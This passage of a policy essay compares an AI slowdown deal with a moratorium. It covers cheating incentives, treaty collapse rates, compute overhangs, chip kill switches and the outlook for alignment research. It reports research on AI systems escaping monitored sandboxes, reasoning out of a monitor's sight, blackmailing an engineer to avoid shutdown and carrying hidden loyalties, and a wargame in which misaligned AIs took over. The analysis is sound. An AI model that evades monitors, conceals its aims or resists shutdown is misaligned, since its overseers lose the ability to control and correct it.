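Penalties can make up some of the difference. If a project has a chance *q* of succeeding, would gain *G* if it did and would lose *P* if caught, cheating is worthwhile when *qG* is greater than (1 − *q*)*P*. At *q* = 10%, the penalty has to be at least a ninth of the gain to deter cheating. Under Plan A, the gain is smaller because rivals have strong AI too, and a country that lost its legal data centres would lose a large part of its economy. Under a moratorium, the gain is larger and the cheat has less legal AI to lose, so other countries would have to threaten something else. MIRI proposes starting with sanctions and escalating to cyberattacks and the seizure or disabling of hardware. The reader who favoured dismantling expected bombing. Those threats might deter a small country, but they are less credible against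 the United States or China, which have nuclear weapons.

This is an advantage of the deal, though it depends on the deal producing the wealth its supporters predict. A moratorium that is much more likely to detect covert projects could still deter them better, since a penalty about a hundredth as large as the gain from success is enough to deter a project with a 1% chance of succeeding.

### Signing in order to slow a rival

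A government might sign an agreement mainly to slow its rival down. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog described Plan A as a trade in which the United States gives up some of its lead in return for several years of alignment research, knowing that China will cheat in small ways and eventually leave. On this view, the deal could still be worth making if the alternative were worse.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that a shared fear doesn't amount to a bargain that both sides have reason to keep. Plan A would give China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. Those terms might persuade China to sign, but they are also the ones the United States would find hardest to accept.

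Friedman's objection complicates the usual account of Chinese cheating, because if China gains that much from a deal both countries obey, it also has a lot to lose by being caught. If the United States could no longer rely on the agreement, it would go back to racing, probably with more compute, and China would lose the slowdown it wanted. A wish to slow America is therefore a reason for China to sign, but isn't by itself a reason to run a covert project.

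The United States has a stronger motive to run a covert project than this story suggests. It would be giving up its lead, and a covert project could start from its companies' models, which would be the best available. American officials might also want a hidden project as insurance against a Chinese one. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* says Plan A is meant to give both countries time to become confident in their systems without worrying that the other is racing ahead. If both governments keep a small project in reserve because they don't quite believe the other is holding back, each will have good reason to distrust the other.

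A moratorium changes these motives. It stops the leader completely, so a country that is behind gains a longer delay, but no new algorithms or place at the frontier. China would have less to lose by cheating than under Plan A, and the United States would not have to hand over its research. Which government would be more tempted to cheat is a political judgement that neither the smuggling record nor the estimates of research speed can settle.

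## What happens if the agreement breaks down

An agreement can end without anyone cheating. A new president who dislikes it may withdraw, a war over Taiwan may stop the inspections, or the parties may let it expire because they can't agree on a replacement. A fragile agreement might still be worth having if its collapse only put everyone back where they started, but perhaps not if the years of restraint made the next race much faster than the one the agreement had stopped.

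### The record of earlier agreements

The AI Futures Project thinks there is about a 50% chance that Plan A would dissolve or become badly degraded before a covert project could reach top-expert AI by 2040. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by a member of the team, gives the same 50% chance for the first ten years of an international slowdown, or 6.7% a year if the risk is constant. The post gives a covert project about a 20% chance of overtaking the deal or of getting close enough to force the other parties to act. The team's 10% estimate covers only a project that reaches top-expert AI undetected. According to the post, a collapse would turn out slightly better than a successful covert project, but it is the bigger concern because it is much more likely.

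The team's wargames are one source of this pessimism. Larsen, who led the work on Plan A, says that long slowdowns often break down in them. About ten of the team's roughly 100 games began with the United States and China having informally agreed to something like Plan A. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that those games went much better on average than the others, although a couple went horribly wrong. The ten games can show how a deal might fail, but they can't establish how likely failure is, especially since the organisers also wrote the plan.

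The history of arms control gives a rough check on the 50% figure. By 2020, governments had cancelled two of the main nuclear treaties, and New START was in danger of ending too (Carnegie Endowment, 2020).

| Agreement | In force | How it ended | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew | 30 years |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew, accusing Russia of violations | 31 years |
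| New START | 2011–2026 | It expired without a successor | 15 years |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2016–2018 | The United States withdrew | 2 years |

These four agreements lasted a combined 78 years, so one ended for about every 20 years of operation. That is a risk of about 5% a year, or 40% over ten years, which is close to the team's figure. But the sample leaves out agreements that are still in force, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes arms control look more fragile than it is. On the other hand, an AI agreement would have to survive much faster technical change than nuclear missiles went through, and missiles were never a large part of anyone's economy.

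New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, had weakened long before it expired. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, so inspectors worked for only nine of the treaty's fifteen years. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026) reports that President Trump declined to take up a proposal from President Putin as the treaty ended. The two countries now have no agreed limits on these weapons for the first time in over 50 years, as Messmer notes in *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (2026). Two nuclear powers can go without inspections for a while because neither can build a decisive arsenal in a few months, but a similar gap could be fatal under an AI agreement.

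The Iran deal, which relaxed sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme, failed in a different way. The United States left in May 2018, under a new president, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. A new leader can abandon a deal even when verification shows that the other side is keeping its promises.

The Iran deal was also a political commitment that the US Senate never ratified. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* calls legally binding treaties the most stable form of arms control because they are comparatively hard to leave. An AI agreement would probably last longer as a treaty, though treaty status offers only limited protection against withdrawal. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty after six months' notice, without a vote in Congress.

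### Whether a longer halt is more fragile

If an agreement has a 6.7% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 75% chance of collapsing within 20 years and an 87% chance within 30. This risk is the main reason Kokotajlo's team prefers Plan A to a shutdown. Kokotajlo says evidence that deals could stay stable for decades would be a strong argument for something more like a shutdown.

However, the argument compares a long moratorium with a short deal, and the deal may also be long. Plan A lets the pause at top-expert AI continue until alignment is solved, so the deal might also have to last 30 years. If both agreements need to last equally long, the more fragile one is whichever is more likely to break down in any given year.

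A deal probably gets harder to hold together the longer it lasts. The number of chips grows each year, so a party that broke away could race faster, and a party that suspected its rival would have more to fear. More countries and companies also become able to start an intelligence explosion, and any of them could wreck the agreement. Progress on alignment may add to the strain. Kokotajlo describes a future in which a new president is enthusiastic about AI and American companies say they can now see a safe path to superintelligence. Other governments are not convinced, but the companies go ahead.

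What people give up under a moratorium strains the agreement. Patients would go without drugs that better AI might have discovered, and voters would get no tangible benefit to make them value the agreement. After ten safe years, people may also come to think the danger was exaggerated. But if governments hold the number of chips constant, a country gains little more by defecting in the tenth year than in the first.

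A deal would probably be more stable at first, while its benefits were growing, and a moratorium with a cap on chips might be more stable later, but nobody has good evidence either way. Even a small difference could matter. With a 4% risk of collapse each year, a moratorium would take 17 years to reach the 50% cumulative chance of collapse that the team expects a slowdown to reach in ten.

### Davidson's "dry tinder" calculation

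Plan A holds back algorithms while the world keeps building data centres. In his essay for Forethought, Davidson calls the accumulated chips "dry tinder" because they would make AI progress very fast if the race restarted. The usual term is an overhang, meaning stored compute or unused algorithms that would allow a sudden jump in capability if restrictions ended.

Davidson uses the growth rates in Plan A's supplement. Compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030, which makes it roughly 100 times as large by the start of 2033. It grows fivefold again in 2033 and then by about 60% a year until 2040, which multiplies it by about another 100. Davidson assumes that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion five times faster. An explosion would therefore be 25 times faster (5 × 5) in 2033 than in 2030, and about 600 times faster (5⁴) by 2040. One that would have taken a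 year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040.

Small changes to the assumed ratio have large effects because the ratio is raised to the fourth power by 2040. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower guess, that ten times as much compute would make research about three times faster. At that ratio, the same year of progress would take about six weeks in 2033 and four or five days in 2040. Researchers have no experience of AI research with 10,000 times today's compute, so either ratio could stop holding long before compute reaches that level.

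A commenter on Davidson's essay gave a reason to expect the ratio to fail, which is that some steps take a fixed amount of time. If an experiment needs a week to produce a result, extra chips don't shorten it. Suppose a tenth of the year is spent on such waiting. If Davidson's ratio holds for everything else, the explosion takes 50 days in 2033 and 37 days in 2040. On that assumption, most of the time is lost by 2033, and the second hundredfold increase removes little more. The 14-hour figure is best read as a lower limit that would apply if AIs found a way around every delay. Even 37 days is very little time for governments to understand what is happening and agree on a response.

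The calculation also leaves out some things that would make a collapse worse. By the mid-2030s the parties would already have top-expert AI, so they would begin the race much closer to superintelligence. They would also have a list of published algorithms that the Consortium had banned as too dangerous, and a defector could start using all of them almost immediately. If these algorithms had the same effect as another tenfold increase in compute, Davidson's figure of two weeks for 2033 would shrink to three days.

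How much this should worry someone depends on the risk they expect without a deal. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion without a deal were already 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it 100 times faster could hardly make matters worse. But for someone who thinks that a shortage of compute would otherwise prevent an explosion and that the risk of extinction is only 10%, Plan A could create the danger it was meant to avoid.

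Whether a deal that might collapse reduces the risk of catastrophe depends on how dangerous a collapse would be and how high the risk is without a deal. Suppose the deal has an even chance of collapsing. If the risk is 10% without a deal and 2% under one that holds, the deal reduces the overall risk only if fewer than 18% of collapses end in catastrophe. If the risk is 80% without a deal and 10% under one that holds, the deal is worth making even if every collapse ends in catastrophe, because the overall risk falls to 55%.

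### Destroying the chips before anyone can use them

Plan A's safeguard is mutually assured compute destruction. Each new American chip would stop working unless it kept receiving coded messages from China, and Chinese chips would depend on the United States in the same way. The United States would also build its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily seize them, and China would build its own in Canada. If either country tried to seize the other's data centres, the owners would presumably wreck their chips so that the rival couldn't use them.

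Each country would keep a reserve of compute, which the team calls cold storage, beyond its rival's reach. The reserves would roughly match what each country had before the deal. A collapse would therefore return the world to roughly 2030 levels of compute, at which an intelligence explosion might take a year instead of days. The algorithms discovered since then would remain, but so would the alignment research.

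Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the plan could work without this safeguard but would be riskier. Frightened governments might attack each other's data centres anyway, and he wants them to have a less violent way to do it. He isn't set on Canada or Mongolia as hosts, and he expects that some countries would volunteer because they would gain jobs and some power over the chips. But he thinks the negotiations over who can destroy whose chips could easily fail.

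Davidson doubts that the parties would detect a breach quickly enough. A defector could start by corrupting the monitoring equipment, perhaps with the help of millions of expert-level AIs looking for weaknesses. It could then run the explosion in secret and keep copying the results elsewhere, to have a head start even if it lost its data centres. Kokotajlo answers that the training centres would publish their activity as it happened, and rival companies and governments would read the logs. That is much better than a monthly audit, but it works only if the logs are accurate, and it works less well as compute grows. On Davidson's figures, the explosion would take a fortnight in 2033, so most of it would remain after a two-day delay, but by 2040 it would be over within those two days.

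Destroying the chips might also take too long. The defector could secretly disable the kill switches and fly in troops to defend the buildings. Davidson suggests banning a country's armed forces from the area around its own data centres. Plan A uses both the switches and the foreign sites, so a defector would have to defeat two quite different systems.

Stopping an intelligence explosion by destroying data centres becomes harder once a third power can start one. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within reach of only the United States and the rest within reach of only China, neither country could destroy them all by itself. The United States would then need China's help to stop Europe, but China might instead join Europe in racing against the United States.

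### Whether anyone would press the button

Davidson worries most that a government would be able to destroy a defector's chips but choose not to. Nuclear deterrence works because each side holds back for fear of retaliation. Under Plan A, the same fear would protect the defector. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed the American data centres, the United States would destroy China's too, so China might prefer to keep its chips and race.

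The division of chips gives China another reason to hesitate. Under the plan, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20%. In cold storage, the shares are 80% and 8%. Carrying out the threat would reduce China's compute from more than half of the United States' total to a tenth of it.

Davidson argues that the parties would have to destroy chip factories and robots as well as data centres, since a country with billions of robots could soon rebuild everything else. By then, these factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy. He notes that Nvidia has already persuaded the US government to relax export controls on its chips, and the pressure against destroying most of the economy would be far greater.

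Kokotajlo agrees that destroying the chips would be enormously expensive and says that it should be. If it were cheap, governments would threaten it in every trade dispute. He wants them to do it only to prevent something they fear even more than the loss, such as being conquered by a rival's superintelligence. If they wouldn't destroy the chips even then, he reasons, they must think things will probably turn out fine.

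This reply assumes that governments judge the danger correctly. A government that considered a lost race ten times as bad as losing its chips would act only if it put the chance of losing at more than 10%. Its rival could therefore go ahead with a project that everyone thought had a 9% chance of ending in disaster, and the true chance might be much higher. Kokotajlo acknowledges this worry but thinks the world would still be better off than it is now, because people would have had several years to study the risks and criticise the safety cases. He may well be right, but this is a weaker defence of building so many extra chips, because a reckless project that governments allowed would move far more slowly without them.

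As a possible fix, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a breach. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy most of the economy. Governments would also have to trust AIs with that decision before anyone had fully solved alignment.

### What a moratorium would leave behind

A moratorium that lets chip factories keep running, as the MIRI treaty does, can also leave an overhang. Companies that could only run existing models would probably buy fewer chips than under Plan A, but they might still buy a lot.

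The table shows how long a year-long explosion would take if each arrangement collapsed after ten years. It uses Davidson's ratio and ignores waiting time, better algorithms and any new chips that countries build after the collapse. The 30% growth rate is only an illustration. The last row assumes that 10% of chips fail each year and nobody replaces them.

| Arrangement | Compute after ten years | Time the explosion takes |
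|---|---|---|
| Plan A, with no chips destroyed | 10,000 times as much | 14 hours |
| Plan A, with the new chips destroyed | About the same as before the deal | About a year |
| Moratorium, with chips growing 30% a year | 14 times as much | Two months |
| Moratorium, with the stock of chips held constant | The same | A year |
| Moratorium, with the factories dismantled | About a third as much | Two years |

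A moratorium therefore leaves a much smaller stock of chips than Plan A unless someone carries out the threat of destruction. It should also leave fewer unused algorithms. If Scher is right that a research ban might allow only about one ordinary year of software progress in a decade, a defector would have few new algorithms to exploit.

The more serious worry is that a moratorium could end in a fast race before researchers had learned much about making AI safe. Something like this happened in roughly two of the AI Futures Project's wargames. In one that Kokotajlo described, the players tried a cruder version of Plan A. They limited the compute for AI development but could not see how companies used it, so they kept tightening the limit. Few researchers could work with advanced AIs, and the AIs could not do alignment research themselves. After a couple of years, a new American administration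 lifted the restrictions. Companies rushed to build superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* also argues, in more general terms, that a badly run pause can leave the world worse off if it uses up political support and the leading country's advantage while chips accumulate. Safety research done too early may also be useless later. For example, if there had been a long pause before the transformer was invented, researchers would have had to discard most of what they had learned once it arrived. The author still thinks that a simple, clumsy slowdown is probably better than none.

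The wargames are a warning about limiting compute without transparency, but a moratorium could include transparency. The MIRI treaty would put inspectors inside data centres and allow exceptions for safety evaluations. But it could easily become cruder in practice if officials couldn't tell safety research from other research and refused both.

### Capping hardware and letting software advance

Davidson's preferred remedy is to reverse Plan A, so that governments would ban new data centres and chip factories while AI improved slowly through better software. If such a deal collapsed, the parties would need years to build the extra chips. Kokotajlo called this "a very reasonable alternative plan" and said he would be very happy with a version of Plan A that worked this way.

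Davidson would cap the number of chips and keep the monitoring. In the wargames, the players instead limited how much compute companies could use for development, without knowing what the companies used it for, and that limit failed. Under a cap on chips alone, governments could still approve safety research and keep its results public.

Kokotajlo still has several reasons to prefer more hardware. He thinks a larger model of a familiar kind is only slightly riskier than the last one, but the methods that kept earlier models under control may not work on a new design. Extra compute would also let companies choose safer but less efficient designs. Many current models reason in written text, which people can monitor, but future models may reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't read, because it is more efficient. If written reasoning needed ten times as much compute, a world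 that was building more chips could make up the difference within a year or two, while a world with a fixed supply would get only a tenth as much done.

Plan A's other drawback is that some of its progress would leak to covert projects. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* assumes that half of this progress would come from compute and half from algorithms and data. It estimates that if nearly all research were published, 38% of the total progress would reach covert projects in a usable form. If all progress came from algorithms, the figure would be 67%.

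Suppose the declared projects make their AI 100 times as effective. If half of the progress comes from compute and 38% of the total leaks, a covert project's AI becomes about 6 times as effective, and the declared projects extend their lead 17-fold. If all of the progress comes from algorithms, the covert project's AI becomes 22 times as effective, and the lead grows less than fivefold. Keeping researchers in sealed sites could cut the leakage to about 14%, but the post estimates that outsiders would then get almost none of the information they needed to judge whether the work was safe.

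Davidson says he isn't sure which approach is safer, but he argues for starting with software because it is easier to change course. If new designs proved too hard to align, governments could allow more chips. If they started with hardware and then found that they couldn't destroy it quickly, they would have to persuade people to give up extremely valuable data centres. Kokotajlo counters that software is hard to reverse because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. If governments switched from software to hardware, everything they had already published would still be available.

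The team's own estimates lend some support to Davidson. If collapse is more than twice as likely as being overtaken by a covert project, it could be worth accepting more leakage to make a collapse less dangerous. How much more is unclear, because the 20% estimate for covert projects is based on Plan A's mix of hardware and software and would rise under his proposal.

As a middle option, governments could let compute grow tenfold before capping it. That would be enough for Kokotajlo's example of a safer design that needs ten times the compute. If the agreement then collapsed, the intelligence explosion would take about ten weeks instead of 14 hours, by Davidson's ratio. The parties would have to hold the cap while companies that wanted more chips lobbied them to raise it.

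## Which arrangement gives alignment research the better chance

The years that an agreement gains are useful only if researchers spend them learning how to align superintelligence. Larsen thinks the key quantity is how much each extra year raises the chance of success. This also depends on how much help researchers get from AI. Under a regulated deal, each year might help a lot, because researchers would work with AIs that kept improving until they matched top experts. Under a moratorium, researchers would have only existing AIs, so each year would probably help less, but they might have more years.

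Nobody has measured either curve, but Kokotajlo gave rough estimates for one of them in the 80,000 Hours interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise. He thinks alignment research would probably take more than a few months, and probably more than a decade if only humans did it. He finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers of human ability, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could finish it in a few years.

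He expects the work to be slow because engineers may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and restart training with a different design. Safe methods may also take more time and compute. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopted Plan A.

### Why a deal would use AI researchers

Supporters of a deal argue that AIs near the level of top experts can do useful alignment research, and that people can safely get this work from them before fully trusting them. They also argue that researchers can learn things from stronger systems that they can't learn from weaker ones, and that time is short because any agreement will probably collapse eventually. If all four claims are true, a moratorium would waste much of the time it gained.

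*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises rough notes by Greenblatt and Larsen on how capable AIs that do research should be. They would stop making AIs generally smarter at about the point where the AIs could take over AI research and safety work, provided people could also make them trustworthy. Less capable AIs would help less, and more capable ones might not help much more, because people would have to hold them back until someone understood their results.

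The notes are for a company 1 to 12 months ahead of its rivals, much less time than Plan A would provide. Greenblatt and Larsen say that a company with a larger lead could stop earlier and still have time to work at the higher level later. By the same reasoning, governments with ten years could set a lower ceiling than a company in a race, at least at first.

There is some evidence that AIs can do useful research. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, people already use AI systems to speed up AI research and development. But engineers can check much of that work by running the code and seeing whether the new model is better, so this evidence doesn't show whether an AI could lead research on a question with no such test.

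### Getting work from AIs that people don't trust

People could confine an untrusted AI, restrict what it can reach, have other AIs watch it, and check its work before using it. These measures all depend on monitorability, which AISI defines as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

A monitor can read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) called this a promising but fragile opportunity and asked developers to consider how their decisions might affect it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report on the same tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they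 expected.

The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) describes an AISI test of how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had solved only six-minute problems. Monitoring a model's written reasoning cannot reveal reasoning that the model never writes down.

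AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (environments that limit what a program can do) while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. A newer model, identified only by the code name DERWENT, succeeded in 32% of its attempts.

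These tests don't show that the AIs doing research in Plan A's data centres would escape. AISI used a version of Mythos without its usual safeguards and told it to escape, and the monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Plan A's physical confinement would also be far stronger than a weak simulated sandbox. But its AIs would be much more capable than Mythos 5.2, and the trend is towards AIs that are harder to monitor. A moratorium that held AI at its 2025 level would leave researchers with assistants that are less capable but easier to monitor.

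### Millions of experts

One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement could not take seriously the idea that millions of human-level AIs could work for ten years and people would still get to choose whether to hand over power. On this view, rules and inspections would not keep so many capable AIs within the existing political order, because the AIs would understand the systems used to control them and people would depend on them more each year.

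A member of the team replied that anyone making the objection must reject one of two assumptions in Plan A: that precautions can be strong enough for AIs up to the level of top experts, and that alignment research then takes a couple of years. The pause would last longer if the research did, and governments would have to pause at a lower level if the precautions worked only for weaker AIs. The reader answered that, for control to work, people would have to go back to AIs from before reasoning models, and that OpenAI's first reasoning models may have been the point of no return.

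The team's reply is reasonable if people discover that the precautions are failing in time to lower the ceiling. But if misaligned AIs concealed their aims, as Kokotajlo fears, nobody would know that the ceiling was too high. Governments could allow for this by setting the ceiling well below the highest level that seemed safe, but they would then get less help with alignment.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

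The most informative published experiments on the training itself are in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The team at Anthropic put models in fictional situations where they could achieve a goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. It then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often the model misbehaved. Training amounts are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

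| Extra training | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| About the same amount, with the AI also explaining its values | 3% |
| 85 million tokens of such explanations | 1% |
| 3 million tokens of an AI advising people who face ethical dilemmas | 1% |

The advice was much less like the test than the other material, because a person faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it, while in the test the AI itself had to act. Yet 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on situations similar to the test could bring the test score close to zero while the model still misbehaved elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment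 harder to detect without removing much of it.

An AI did some of the most valuable work in this experiment. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution for it. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate of misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. This is a small example of the AI help that a deal depends on. The researchers could tell that the step worked because they had a test to run afterwards.

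The experiments also give some support to the claim that researchers can learn new things from stronger systems. Nearly all of the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats. That had been enough for earlier models, which people mostly used for chatting, but it was not enough for models that could use tools and act on their own. Researchers who had studied only chatbots could not have observed this failure. But the same finding should worry anyone who plans to keep developing stronger systems, because training that works at one level of capability can stop working at the next, and the step to superintelligence is bigger than the step from chatbots to agents.

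Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values a developer intended, and then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on the same examples could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on first. This is another reason for caution, because a developer can't infer a model's values from the good behaviour it was trained on. In a comment on *Claude is now alignment pretrained*, one reader similarly argued that Anthropic's results can't show whether a model has absorbed ethical values or only something that correlated with them in training.

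AISI wrote in December 2026 that alignment is not solved and that developers can't yet guarantee their systems will always behave as intended. Together, the 2026 results suggest that people are getting better at aligning models they can test. But the results can't show that the methods would work on a superintelligence, which might recognise every test and could do things that no test had covered.

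### Answers that nobody can check

The main argument for a moratorium is that AI can't be trusted to do the hardest alignment research. Some alignment research has a measurable result, such as how often a model attempts blackmail. But there is no such test for whether a system much more intelligent than its makers will keep its aims after redesigning itself several times. Arnold reports that sceptics expect any AI that could solve the hard parts of alignment to be too dangerous and untrustworthy already, so its makers would have to solve alignment before they could trust it with the work.

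The AI could cause a disaster without being hostile. It might have been trained to produce work that experts approve of, and experts might approve of a persuasive mistake. A computer can check a mathematical proof, which would help with some questions, but people would still have to decide whether the theorem described the actual danger. Having other AIs check the first one's work would help only if they didn't share its blind spots.

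A participant in the discussion of *The Checklist*, an essay about what success in AI safety would involve, accepts that before people can defer to AI experts, they must rule out serious misalignment and also ensure that the AIs are good enough at philosophy and make an honest effort on questions that are almost impossible to check. The participant still expects serious misalignment to be the hardest part, and would want more than three years before anyone had to build AIs substantially smarter than people.

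Another reader of Plan A noticed that it doesn't explain how its superintelligences became good at philosophy. One author agreed that getting AIs to be good at philosophy might be very difficult and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. As a partial answer, the author said that under Plan A many people would have access to roughly human-level AIs for years and would hopefully make progress on the problem in that time.

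Arnold adds that commercial pressure affects people's judgement. A researcher whose employer has to release its next model soon has a strong motive to believe that current safety methods are good enough. A moratorium would remove this pressure, because there would be no next model to release. A deal would only weaken it, because companies would still compete for customers with models below the ceiling and would want regulators to raise the ceiling.

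### Research without stronger AI

Under a moratorium, researchers could work on the theory of goal-directed systems and study how existing models work internally. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argues that such theorists will have almost no use for large amounts of compute for a few decades, so a chip shortage would slow the companies but not the theorists. This is probably true of theory but not of interpretability, since researchers need trained models to study. Existing models would give them plenty to do, although their findings might not apply to later designs.

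A moratorium could also end before the theorists had finished, and the race that followed would begin without the AI assistants that a deal would have produced by then. Arnold replies that development after a moratorium wouldn't have to be fast, because governments that still had control could stop now and later develop AI as slowly as they would have under a deal. This answers the objection only if governments end the moratorium by choice.

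Some supporters of a long halt would use the time to make people more intelligent. One reader told Kokotajlo that this was what the extra decades were for. In the reader's view, researchers may be further from solving alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon, so the best course is to leave the problem to wiser people. The participants in that discussion considered several methods:

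- Genetic changes before birth seemed the most promising. One participant thought that they would very likely raise intelligence by two standard deviations, or 30 IQ points, and quite possibly by three to six.
- Gene editing in adults looks much harder. A researcher who had once proposed it now calls that proposal very overoptimistic and thinks that it needs major breakthroughs.
- Brain implants might connect people to computers or to one another, but nobody in the discussion had strong evidence of how much this would help.
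- Whole brain emulation would run a copy of a human mind on a computer. One participant considered it much riskier than most of the other methods and doubted that a map of the brain's wiring would be enough.

Kokotajlo thinks enhancement is one of several ways the world could become better prepared, along with reliable lie detectors and better public debate. He also points out that many of the people now racing to build superintelligence are highly intelligent, so a more intelligent generation might race faster. The reader answered that most enhanced people would probably want to stop the ones who raced.

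The more serious difficulty is how long this would take. The researcher who proposed gene editing in adults expects genetic changes before birth to become possible within a couple of decades. If that took 20 years, and the children began doing research at 20, the first of them would start 40 years after the halt. The AI Futures Project's figures imply a 6.7% annual risk of collapse for a slowdown, and at that rate an agreement would have a 6% chance of lasting 40 years. The chance would be 20% if the annual risk were 4%, and 67% if it were 1%.

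Emulation might be faster, but probably only with AI's help. According to a very low-confidence guess in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a huge and well-funded effort might achieve it within three to five years of having quite powerful AIs. People could have untrusted AIs work on emulation instead of alignment, then let the emulated humans take over the alignment research. Larsen would also turn to enhancement if AIs under human control proved unable to do the alignment research. Human enhancement is therefore also an option under a deal, and its quickest form may need AIs that a moratorium would forbid.

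### Easy alignment and hard alignment

Suppose first that alignment is fairly easy, meaning that human researchers would need 25 years to solve it and people can usually tell a good answer from a bad one. Under a deal, researchers work at the human pace for five years while AI improves to the level of top experts. The AIs then do the remaining 20 years of work ten times as fast, so the project takes seven years. The answer people end up trusting has a 90% chance of being right.

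Now suppose that alignment is hard. Under the deal, the AIs again produce a convincing answer after seven years, but it has only a 10% chance of being right, and nobody can tell whether it is. Human researchers can't solve the problem unaided. Under a moratorium, enhanced researchers start work after 40 years and succeed ten years later. In both cases, the deal has a 6.7% risk of collapse each year and the moratorium has a 4% risk, and researchers under the moratorium always know whether they have succeeded, an assumption that favors the moratorium. These numbers are illustrative.

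| | Alignment solved | People trust a wrong answer | Agreement collapses first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, under a deal | 55% | 6% | 38% |
| Easy, under a moratorium | 36% | 0% | 64% |
| Hard, under a deal | 6% | 55% | 38% |
| Hard, under a moratorium | 13% | 0% | 87% |

If alignment is easy, the deal does better because it needs to last only seven years. If alignment is hard, the moratorium does better, though it still probably fails. Either arrangement can collapse, which returns people to a race they might survive, or research can produce a wrong answer about alignment, which leads people to deliberately hand control to a misaligned superintelligence. For someone confident that alignment is hard, the deal's 55% chance of the second failure is a stronger argument against it than the small difference in the chance of success.

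These results depend heavily on how long a moratorium would last. If the moratorium's risk of collapse were below about 2.3% a year, it would have the better chance of success even if alignment were easy. If the risk were above about 5.4% a year, the deal would have the better chance even if alignment were hard. Between those rates, which arrangement is more likely to succeed depends on how hard alignment is. Nobody knows the real rate well enough to say whether it falls in that range.

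Larsen says that giving up on Plan A would require believing a very strong version of the claim that current alignment plans are doomed. On the numbers above, a weaker belief might be enough for someone who thought a halt could last. Governments could also start with a deal and stop the AIs' work if alignment turned out to be hard. They would learn more about its difficulty from studying stronger systems than the models of 2025. But in the hard case people can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so regulators might see a safety case that looked as good as it would if alignment were easy.

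## Who holds power under each arrangement

If researchers solve alignment, AIs will reliably serve whoever controls them. AI could then concentrate power in three ways:

- A company or political faction could use AI to take over its own country.
- One state could use AI to dominate the others.
- Governments could use AI to control their citizens so closely that votes and protests no longer mattered.

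One kind of concentration of power can lead to another. In a hypothetical example from 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a company called Apex AI builds an AI in 2029 that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Its competitors, including some in China, begin their own intelligence explosions within months. The US government fears China will overtake the US, so it merges all American AI development into a single programme. Whoever runs that programme could use it against other countries or against Americans.

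In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo says that a president could hardly use nuclear weapons to become dictator of the United States, but that superintelligence would be extremely effective in domestic politics too. He thinks there is a very real chance that the country would stop being a democracy.

### How a deal would spread power

In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander writes that one company might win the AI race as Google won search, but would collect the income that now goes to workers across the world economy. Plan A would prevent this by capping the leaders' capabilities while public research let others catch up. Smaller powers would get a share of compute in return for joining. The AI Futures Project predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would have at least a quarter as much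 compute as the leader. The leader could still run four times as many AIs as some of its rivals, but its AIs would be no smarter than theirs.

Public training records would also make it harder to give AIs secret loyalties. According to the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, even a government could hide such a loyalty only if the United States and China colluded.

That may be too confident. Most of the training data would stay in a database that no human could read, partly to keep model weights from leaking. One of the plan's authors acknowledged in the comments on *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that only AIs could fully audit this data. People would be trusting some AIs to find hidden loyalties in others, which is safer if the auditing AIs come from a rival company or country.

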